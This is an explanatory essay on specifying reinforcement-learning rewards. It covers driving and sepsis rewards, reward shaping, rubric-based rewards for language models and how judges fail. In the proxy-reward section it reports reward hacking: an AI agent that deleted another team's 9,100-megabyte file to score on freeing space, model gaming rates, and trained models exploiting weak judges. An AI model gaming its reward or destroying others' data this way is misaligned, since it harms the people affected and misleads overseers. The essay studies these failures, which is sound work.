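# Specifying rewards when no best strategy is known: expert judgement and automated inference

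## Rewards, optimal behaviour, and tasks without an agreed best strategy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. A rule called the reward function assigns a number to each step of the agent's behaviour. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to play board games, fly stratospheric balloons and control robots. Most of them work on benchmark tasks that come with a reward function, but in a real application somebody has to supply one. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considers the choice of reward function a major factor in whether such a project succeeds.

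Choosing a reward is easy for some tasks, but hard for driving, medical treatment, public policy or giving advice, because nobody can fully state the best behaviour. Experts therefore estimate the reward, with no right answer to check their estimate against. Alternatively, a program can infer the reward, for instance from what people do or which outcomes they prefer. Both approaches start from the same formal set-up.

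### States, actions and returns

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state $s$ (for a car, its position, its speed and the traffic around it), and the agent takes an action $a$, such as braking. A transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$, and the reward function $R(s, a)$ gives a number for the step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

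A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each situation. One complete sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return. Since the world is partly unpredictable, one policy can produce many different trajectories, so the score of a policy is its expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

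The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Lower values make later rewards count for less, while at 1 a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. Roy gives the rule of thumb that an agent effectively looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, so $\gamma = 0.99$ means roughly 100 steps.

An optimal policy is one with the highest $J$. Because $J$ is defined in terms of $R$, "optimal" has no meaning until someone has fixed a reward. A different reward will generally produce a different ranking of policies and a different optimal policy. In practice, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, even a perfect learning algorithm can do no better than the measure it maximises.

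A small example, adapted from three drives that Knox and colleagues compare, makes this concrete. A car may arrive at its destination (worth 10), stay parked (0) or crash (-50). Suppose that driving carries a 10% risk of a crash and that there is no discounting. The expected return of driving is

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4$$

and since 4 is more than 0, the optimal policy is to drive. Now make the crash worth -100. The same sum gives -1, and the optimal policy is to stay parked, although the car, the road and the risk are exactly as before.

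Doubling all three numbers would change nothing. What matters is the exchange rate between them: at -50, one crash cancels five arrivals, and driving beats parking as long as the risk stays below one in six. (No regulator would accept that, so these values are only good for arithmetic; how experts choose the numbers in practice is the subject of the next section.)

### Tasks with an outside standard, and tasks without one

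A reward can be easy to specify even when nobody knows the best strategy. The optimal policy for chess is unknown, but the reward is simple to write because the rules determine who has won. Roy points out that a designer doesn't need to know the solution to a problem, only to be able to rate solutions, which is how a computer could surpass the best human player at Go in 2016.

Much of mathematics and programming works the same way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists proofs that software such as Lean can check, code that must pass tests, and games that end in a win or a loss. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable when it can be checked objectively against a definitive ground truth. The check may miss errors, as when a faulty program passes weak tests, but a better test will expose the fault.

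Other tasks have nothing of this sort, sometimes because no outcome measures success. An essay, for example, has no equivalent of checkmate. One can count its readers or its grammatical errors, but a bad essay may do well on both. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) treats open-ended writing as a task with no verifier, and describes fluent, low-quality text as the usual result of optimising a model without one. Experts can often recognise good writing, but without a verifier their judgement is the only standard.

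In medicine, the difficulty is more often that several goals conflict and nobody has agreed how to weigh them against each other. In treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, survival is easy to count, but doctors also care about organ function and following guidelines. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses a reward function that gives +15 if the patient survives, -15 if the patient dies and -10 for a breach of the guidelines. It also subtracts 0.125 for each point by which the patient worsens on SOFA, a standard score of organ failure. A breach therefore counts as much as a worsening of 80 SOFA points, although the scale stops at 24. This may be a sensible way to keep an agent away from implausible treatments, but it is hard to see what measurement could show that the penalty should be 10 rather than 5.

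Other research on sepsis uses different rewards. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) compares several common ones: one depends on survival alone, one combines organ failure with blood lactate, and one builds on a bedside warning score. Death is among the largest terms in one 2026 sepsis reward, but *medR* (2026) leaves it out of the reward and uses it only afterwards, to judge whether the reward was a good one, on the ground that "simply maximizing survival may move the patient away from wellbeing".

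If each goal has its own reward, one policy dominates another when it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. But if policy A saves more patients and policy B leaves the survivors healthier, neither dominates. Roy notes that there is then no single ranking of policies, and "optimal" loses its ordinary meaning, until somebody supplies a further criterion such as a set of weights.

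In some tasks, the rewards are clear but the best action also depends on what other agents do. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent facing an opponent who always cooperates earns a return of 50 by always defecting and 30 by always cooperating. Against tit for tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, always defecting earns 14 and always cooperating still earns 30.

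Against either opponent alone, the game is an ordinary Markov decision process with an optimal policy. No single policy is optimal against both, because the best opening move is different for each. If an agent does not know which opponent it faces, its policy can be optimal only relative to an assumption about who the opponent is, and the payoffs do not determine that assumption.

Driving combines all of these problems. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) notes that there is no perfect definition of driving, so designers reward things they can measure, such as not having accidents. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car as things a reward might include, and the stakeholders differ by region and manufacturer. Published driving rewards combine many such terms, and *A Comprehensive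 Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists bonuses for each moment without a collision and penalties for steering, braking and time spent, among others. Whether it is wise to pull out at a junction also depends on whether the approaching driver will slow down. The example of the car with three outcomes leaves out nearly all of this, which makes it useful for following an argument.

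### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

Even a reward that everybody accepts can be hard to learn from. If the car gets its reward of 10 only on arrival, an untrained agent may wander for a very long time before it receives any reward. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for steps that look helpful, a practice known as reward shaping.

Adding extra rewards carelessly can change the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it extra reward for progress. The agent learned to ride in circles instead of going to the goal, because it received a bonus on every lap for moving closer and no matching penalty for moving away.

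Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer picks a potential function $\Phi(s)$, a rough guess at how promising each state is, and replaces the reward $r$ with

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A move to a more promising state then usually earns a bonus, and a move back costs one. To see why the optimal policy survives, add up the extra terms over a trajectory of $T$ steps, discounting each as usual:

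$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate potentials cancel because each step subtracts the potential that the step before it added. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this intuition. Only the starting and final terms remain. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every policy because the agent has not yet acted. The final term is zero if the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero. In a task that never ends, it shrinks to zero provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

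In the car example, suppose the destination is three blocks away, $\gamma$ is 1, and the potential is minus the number of blocks left, except in the three final states, where it is zero. Shaping then adds 3 to every outcome, so arriving is worth 13, parking 3 and crashing -47. At a 10% crash risk, driving is worth 7, which is still 4 more than parking.

The condition on final states is easy to overlook, but breaking it can change the optimal behaviour. If the crash risk rises to 20%, driving without shaping is worth -2, so the car should stay parked. Adding the same shaping changes this if the parked car keeps its potential of -3 and a car that crashes one block from the destination keeps its potential of -1. Arriving is still worth 13, but parking is back to 0 and crashing is worth -48. Driving is then worth 0.8, so the agent drives.

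*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that an inaccurate potential doesn't change the ordering of policies, though it may fail to speed up learning. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

The theorem is less reassuring for tasks without an agreed best strategy, because it preserves the optimal policy of whatever reward the designer started with, even a bad one. Knox and colleagues add that in driving, where nobody has written down a true objective, it is often unclear which terms belong to the objective and which are shaping.

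### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The true reward is the one that would fully express what the stakeholders want, though some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that such a reward exists, as a later section explains. Nobody observes it directly, so agents train on a proxy reward that somebody has written or a program has learned. Reward hacking is scoring higher on the proxy while doing worse at what was wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) connects it with Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a high proxy score tends to go with real quality. Later, the score becomes a less reliable sign of quality as optimisation reaches unfamiliar kinds of output for which superficial features dominate the score.

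*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a recent example from tests by the safety firm Gray Swan. An AI agent was asked to free space in a storage area shared by several teams, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The deletion would score highly if the only measure were space freed. Across the firm's reward-hacking scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task 0.8% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. Testers can measure such rates only when they can tell a shortcut from a job done properly.

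Without such a tester, the fault can go unnoticed. Suppose the right value for a crash is -50, but an expert writes -5. At a crash risk of 20%, the true return of driving is -2, so the car should stay parked. The proxy return is $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 5 = 7$, so the agent learns to drive. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates the formal term for such a proxy, "hackable", which means that for some pair of policies it ranks the truly worse one higher. The expert sees nothing wrong during training, because the score climbs to 7 and stays there, just as it would if the numbers were right.

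*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the telltale sign of over-optimisation as a rise in the proxy score while performance on the task falls. Detecting this requires a measure of task performance that is independent of the proxy. In chess, the result of the game provides one. For the car, counting crashes helps, but it does not show how many arrivals a crash is worth, which is the number the expert got wrong. Knox and colleagues looked for research on how to measure whether a reward matches its stakeholders' interests and found none. As far as they could tell, the common practice was to train an agent, observe its behaviour, and consider whether the reward might have caused any problems.

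## Reward functions written by experts

The most direct way to get a reward for driving or medical treatment is to have people who know the task write one. Nobody can check the result against a right answer, but there is still a good case for this approach because others can read and challenge the reward. It is usually a short sum, with points added for arriving and subtracted for a collision, so a regulator, a passenger or a rival engineer can object to one of the numbers and propose another. Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* recommends reporting rewards publicly to help people understand what makes reinforcement learning both powerful and risky.

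A written reward can also describe the result and leave the method to the agent. Knox and colleagues condense the advice of two standard textbooks into a rule: "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". The agent can then find moves that no expert would have suggested, as in Go. Knox argues in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that a well-posed reward could therefore lead to performance far beyond what people can demonstrate, or even recognize when comparing two attempts.

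Anyone can test a written reward before an agent trains on it. For a driving agent, this means imagining a drive, adding up the points it would earn and checking whether the total makes sense. Much of the evidence against expert-written rewards comes from researchers doing this.

### Choosing what to measure

Knox, who also published guidance on the subject with James MacGlashan in 2024, thinks there are no best practices yet and offers only a sketch of some. The designer picks the simplest set of outcomes that separates success from failure, combines them in a formula (preferably a weighted sum), and adjusts the weights until the formula ranks outcomes as the stakeholders do. The designer then evaluates the result and goes back a step if something is wrong.

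Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, turn this sketch into a formal procedure, though they report no experiments with it. The designer first lists everything the task should achieve, then asks why each item matters, and keeps asking until the answer is something that matters for its own sake. For example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" matter because they save time, and "avoid tolls" matters because it saves money.

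The designer then chooses a measurable proxy for each objective. Trip time is easy to measure in seconds. For avoiding collisions, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). This example shows how hard it is to choose a good proxy, because a car that brakes hard to miss a pedestrian also produces a high peak. Where an agent could exploit a measure, they advise using several at once, so that gaming all of them requires behaviour close to what the designer wanted.

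Knox and colleagues tried to define three attributes of driving and ran into trouble with each:

- **Progress.** The obvious measure is the proportion of the route covered. But a taxi that always stops exactly halfway then scores the same, on average, as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. The researchers would much rather have the second taxi.
- **Obeying the law.** One could count the penalties for breaking it, but fines, hours in court and time in prison have no common unit. The penalties also leave out the cost to everyone else.
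- **Passenger experience.** Late braking can frighten a passenger even when the car was never in danger. Surveys would pick this up, but they are intrusive and people report their own experience unreliably. Whether passengers use the service again might be a better measure.

Lists like this tend to grow, and the items overlap. For example, a penalty for collisions and one for repair costs both count damage to the car. To shorten the list, Shi and Knox draw a graph of which outcomes cause which. An outcome needs no term of its own if the reward already accounts for all its direct causes, and a standard algorithm finds the least demanding set of terms that covers every outcome.

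This removes double counting, but it can conflict with the rule about measuring outcomes, because a cause is often a means. If the designer replaces arrival time with speed because speed is easier to measure, the agent is rewarded for speed. The replacement is harmless only if the graph includes every cause that matters, and an expert who could guarantee that would have little need for the procedure. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) finds that mixing even a few means in with the ends can cause severe misalignment.

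For essays or medical advice, the same exercise produces rubrics, lists of weighted criteria that the next section covers.

### Setting the weights

Few people can say what a crash is worth in points, but many can say what risk of a crash they would accept. Knox and colleagues use this to check a reward. They take a safe default (staying parked), a good outcome (arriving) and a bad one (crashing), and look for the risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. This is the indifference point. If $q$ is the probability of a crash, then

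$$R_{\text{parked}} = (1-q)\,R_{\text{arrive}} + q\,R_{\text{crash}}$$

In the car example, parking is worth 0 and arriving is worth 10. Writing the value of a crash as $-C$ and solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{10}{10 + C}$$

With $C = 50$, this gives the 1 in 6 from the previous section. Knox uses these three values to show that a reward can rank the outcomes correctly and still be badly wrong, since nobody would choose a 10% chance of crashing over leaving the car where it is.

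An expert might also use the formula in reverse, to calculate the penalty $C$ from the crash rate that stakeholders would tolerate. If they would tolerate one crash in a million trips, $C$ must be 10 × 999,999, or very nearly 10 million. An expert who picked a penalty because it looked large next to 10 would be very unlikely to choose that number.

Another way to find the weights is to express everything in money. US government agencies put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and Knox and colleagues give the Department of Transportation's 2020 figure of $11.6 million per statistical life. If a trip is worth $10 to its passenger, the reward function should subtract 11.6 million points for a fatal crash for every 10 points it gives for arriving, which implies an acceptable risk of about one fatal crash in 1.2 million trips. This result depends on the value of the trip, which the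 car usually cannot determine. For example, a passenger on the way to a pharmacy may want urgent medicine or a snack.

Indifference points are just as useful in medicine. The previous section described a sepsis reward with 15 points for survival, -15 for death and -10 for a breach of the treatment guidelines. Leaving the reward's smaller terms aside, an agent should break the guidelines only if doing so raises the chance of survival by more than 10/30, or 33 percentage points, because survival and death are 30 points apart. If the designers cut the penalty to 5, the threshold falls to 17 percentage points, and the best treatment changes for every patient whose expected gain from breaking the guidelines is between 17 and 33 percentage points. A doctor can judge whether a threshold of 33 percentage points is too strict more easily than whether a penalty of 10 is. That threshold seems uncomfortably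 high to me for any rule that doctors sometimes break for good reasons.

Shi and Knox set the weights by having an expert make a series of hypothetical choices. Suppose a minute of travel time is worth somewhere between nothing and a dollar. The expert first says whether they would pay $5 to save ten minutes. A yes puts the value above 50 cents a minute, so the next question tests 75 cents, and ten questions narrow the range to about a tenth of a cent. With more terms the geometry is harder, but the number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of terms. The answers can't contradict one another because the method never asks about anything that earlier answers have settled. For the same reason, a careless answer can permanently rule out the right weights, and no later question will expose the mistake.

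Training can undo carefully chosen weights, because some learning algorithms clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. If the range is -1 to 1, an arrival worth 10 and a crash worth -10 million become 1 and -1. Driving then has a higher expected reward than parking, which earns 0, whenever the chance of a crash is below one half.

Discounting can cause similar problems. Knox notes that driving software often takes ten steps a second. At that rate, a discount factor of 0.99 leaves a reward with 10% of its value after 23 seconds and 0.1% after 69 seconds, so a crash a minute away hardly affects what the agent does now. He advises designers to leave discounting out of the definition of any task that has an end, even if the learning algorithm uses it internally.

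### What a review of driving rewards found

Knox and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published from 2017 to 2020. They studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, and had enough information to calculate returns for nine of those. Their eight "sanity checks" are below. Failing any of the first five reveals a fault in the reward, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

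| Check | Sign of a problem | Finding in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward guides behaviour as well as measuring outcomes, with no guarantee that the best policy survives | 13 of 19 used shaping |
| Mismatched preferences | A drive that everyone thinks worse gets a higher return | 7 of 9 rewards score a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The indifference point allows more risk than people accept | None of 9 demands safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's |
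| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents keep doing something undesirable that earns reward | No catastrophic cases; one racing car clung to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about has no effect on the score | No overall count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | No overall count |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tunes the reward until the agent does well | 8 of 8 whose designers described their process |
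| Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as the discount factor or when a drive ends | 9 of 10 |

The second row compares a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. (One of the seven rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.) An example in Knox's slides shows how a reward can favor the car that crashes. A 2019 reward gives up to 1 point per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so ten steps at 80 km/h offset the penalty for a crash.

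A 2018 reward for crossing intersections ranks outcomes in the right order, with 1 point for getting across, -10 for a collision and a small penalty for time. Without the time penalty, crossing scores the same on average as staying put if one crossing in eleven ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues converted such figures into kilometres per collision to compare them with human drivers. The United States lets 16-year-olds drive but bans drunk driving, so the crash rate society tolerates probably lies between the rates for those two groups. Even under the most cautious of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk teenagers and still score better than one that stayed parked.

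The shaping terms included bonuses for overtaking, keeping to the centre of the lane and steering straight. Most are reasonable rules of thumb, but each is wrong in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. In the eight shaped rewards that the researchers studied closely, no designer had separated the shaping from the true reward.

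Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. If the penalty for a crash is 10 million points, an agent that still crashes on half its trips will correctly learn never to move, and so will never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can keep the true penalty in the definition of the task, but start training with a smaller one and raise it as the agent improves. They also suggest starting from a policy that already drives tolerably. Both suggestions are plausible, but the researchers left it to future work to show that they are enough.

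A later review found many of the same faults. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the common flat penalty for collisions, which treats a low-speed scrape the same as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. They prefer penalties that rise with speed or depend on who was hit. Nine of the papers they reviewed left out comfort. Many others measured progress by speed or distance travelled, so a car could earn reward while driving away from its destination.

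Abouelazm and colleagues also recommend a continuous penalty for risky driving, based for example on how many seconds remain before a collision. They argue that without one, a near miss scores the same as a calm drive. Under the rule about measuring outcomes, most of this penalty is shaping, because a correct crash penalty already lowers the average reward for risky driving. But a near miss also frightens people, so it is partly a bad outcome in itself.

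Neither review offers a way to measure how much better one driving reward is than another, and Abouelazm and colleagues still list a validation framework as future work. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) has since proposed a measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences, which a later section examines.

### Tuning by trial and error

The driving researchers worked in a typical way. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. Trial and error can be harmless, as when a designer watches an agent, realises that the reward leaves out something important and adds it, or tunes a separate shaping reward without altering the task. It becomes a problem when the designer changes the definition of success to suit whichever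 algorithm is being trained.

To study this, Booth and colleagues used Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent's score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to go back to the water. A reward for this task assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Because the true score is known, the researchers could check each reward exactly, which nobody can do for driving.

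They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores, then repeated the process with the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward led to between 5,000 and 20,000 hunger-free steps over the whole of training with the first discount factor, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with the second. Switching between learning algorithms had a similar effect in most cases, though that test covered only 107 rewards.

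The researchers then gave 30 people an hour each to train the best agent they could. The participants counted as experts because they had done research with reinforcement learning or passed an in-depth course on it, and most were doctoral students. They each tried about four rewards, and 97% of them added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn the task without it.

53% of participants submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that even a perfect learner would do worse than it should in at least some layouts of the grid. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were close together and failed when they were at opposite corners, so a participant who tested only easy layouts would have seen nothing wrong. Booth and colleagues take this as support for inverse reward design, explained in a later section, which treats a written reward as evidence of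 what its designer wants.

Overfitting was common too. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier tried and dropped a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms in favour of another that scored 1,031. The test shows that their rewards were poor descriptions of the task, since a good description should not depend so heavily on which agent learns from it. The rewards may still have been good choices for the participants' own agents, because the test did not take into account the algorithm and settings that each participant had chosen.

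### Judging each step when the agent adds them up

Booth and colleagues asked the participants to think aloud, which revealed a common mistake. Most (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a number to match. Only 30% mentioned that the agent would add up these numbers over time.

One participant assigned a reward of 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, reasoning that this state is best. The participant assigned 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, -0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry, and -1 to being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number seems reasonable.

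A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids. Walking there earns about 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. The agent can then eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, which earns 10. It walks back hungry and thirsty, and loses 9. The round trip takes 28 steps and earns 3.7, while drinking for 28 steps earns up to 8.4. This is a generous estimate for the trip, because the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food on about 60% of outward journeys.

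The participant wanted 0.3 to mean "better than being thirsty", but the learning algorithm treats it as reward that the agent can accumulate on every step. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step would have been correct and simpler.

Knox gives an even plainer example, in which an agent has to reach a goal as quickly as possible. A reward of -1 per step works, because the return is then minus the time taken. Adding 1 to the reward for every step removes any reason to hurry, and adding 2 means the agent should never arrive, because each extra step then earns a point. All three rewards treat every step alike, so a designer who judges steps one at a time will see no difference between them. Knox asks whether the word "reward", which suggests praise, is itself part of the problem.

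### Can non-experts write rewards?

Trained researchers make these mistakes, and the public might do much worse, which would weaken the argument that anyone can read and debate a written reward. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested this with people recruited online, most of whom had never taken a course on AI. Fifteen participants watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. They tried to produce the behaviour in each video twice, once by listing the facts that should be true at the end and once by filling in a table of scores.

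The rewards were right 47% of the time and the lists of goals only 18%. People usually got goals wrong by including something true only along the way, such as the robot holding the suitcase, which made the goal impossible. Rewards lost this advantage when Rani and colleagues changed the videos to show more clearly which facts stopped being true, and five new participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. In another version, where 15 people scored states without reference to actions, both figures were 67%.

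People still found rewards harder to write than goals. In the main study, they took an average of 149 seconds to write a reward and 82 seconds to write a goal, and 87% found goals easier.

People did better at reading rewards than at writing them. A separate group of 15 saw a finished reward and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce, and 91% of their choices were correct. This is encouraging for public debate about rewards, but the tasks involved only six or seven facts and no chance events, so nobody had to weigh a small risk of a crash against the benefit of arriving. The people writing rewards also had a video of exactly what the agent should do, which designers lack in driving and medicine.

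## Expert-written rubrics as rewards for language models

A reward for medical advice has to score a piece of writing, rather than count seconds and collisions as a reward for driving can. Rubrics have become a common way to score writing. For each question, an expert lists what a good answer should include or avoid and gives each criterion a weight. A second language model, the judge, reads an answer and marks each criterion as met or unmet. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

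People can inspect a rubric as easily as a written driving reward, but the expert no longer controls the scoring, because the judge has to interpret every criterion many thousands of times during training.

### Turning marks into a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

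Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. A maths problem with a known answer is the special case with one criterion.

Their weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall such as misinformation. Suppose someone with crushing chest pain asks what to do. The rubric has one essential criterion, telling them to call an ambulance at once, and four optional ones: listing common causes, suggesting a follow-up appointment, giving advice on diet and recommending a symptom diary. The total weight is 2.2.

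An answer that consists only of "call an ambulance now" scores 1.0/2.2, or 0.45, while one that covers the four optional points but never mentions an ambulance scores 1.2/2.2, or 0.55. The dangerous answer scores higher even though the weights rank the criteria correctly. Raising the essential criterion's weight above 1.2 would fix this rubric, but not one with a longer list of optional points.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. This removes the fixed relative weights of the criteria, but it also makes the rating less transparent, because nobody can see how the judge weighed one criterion against another.

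### How physicians wrote and marked HealthBench

The best-known expert rubrics come from HealthBench, a test of health advice that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 physician-written criteria, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion either adds points for something an answer should do or subtracts points for something it should not. The language model GPT-4.1 grades the answers.

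Many of the 262 physicians involved in HealthBench also marked answers, so their agreement can be measured. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks, covering 34 general "consensus" criteria that apply across many conversations. Usually two physicians marked the same criterion on the same answer, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. It scored 0.709 out of 1 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight.

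Most of the variation in the physicians' marks, 81.8%, was specific to the case. The criterion explained 15.8% and the identity of the physician only 2.4%, so neither vague criteria nor differences in strictness between markers explain most of the disagreement. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, but they did not change when the medicine itself was uncertain. Filling in missing details might therefore help, though Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that such gaps account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

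Later sections discuss how to combine experts who disagree and whether agreement between judges shows that a reward is valid. The more immediate concern for training is that, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a judge's mistakes only add noise when it grades a fixed set of answers, but training gives the model an incentive to exploit any systematic mistake.

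### The first gains from training

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on a similar number of science prompts. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the training algorithm raised the probability of answers that scored above the group's average. For comparison, they trained the same model on ratings from 1 to 10 that a judge gave without a rubric.

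The rubrics led to relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both figures come from the version in which the judge read the rubric and gave one overall rating. The version that used a weighted sum did somewhat less well, and Gunjal and colleagues say fixed weights may be brittle.

Language models, not experts, wrote most of these rubrics, producing 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt from a reference answer. A smaller experiment on HealthBench suggests that this does little harm to performance. Training on physician-written rubrics led to a score of 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for model-written ones. The score fell to 32.0% when the model wrote rubrics without a reference answer, so the expert's knowledge still mattered. Training on the judge's ratings without a rubric led to a score of 23.9%.

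The HealthBench gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test used rubrics much like the ones in training and the same judge, GPT-4o-mini. A model that had merely learned to score well with that judge would also have improved. The gain was much smaller on the multiple-choice questions, which do not have this problem.

### Errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric

A trained model can earn an undeserved reward in two ways. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it is not, or the rubric may leave out something that makes an answer bad. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to measure the two separately.

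They trained another small Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, with a weak judge or a strong one. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the answers again using the same rubrics. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 76% to 83% of criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92%.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share, weighted by importance, of the criteria newly marked as met by the judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

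The errors were of three kinds, each roughly a third of the total. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited a claim that the answer never made, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, so a better judge seems to make fewer errors of each kind.

To look for gaps in the rubrics, the researchers had the panel compare medical answers from the untrained model with answers from the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower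 for conciseness.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics reward inclusion too heavily. They classified nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to checking that claims were true or that the answer avoided something. This imbalance is understandable because an expert can list the facts an answer should mention but not every way it could mislead. HealthBench's physicians did better but still put 76.1% of the weight on inclusion.

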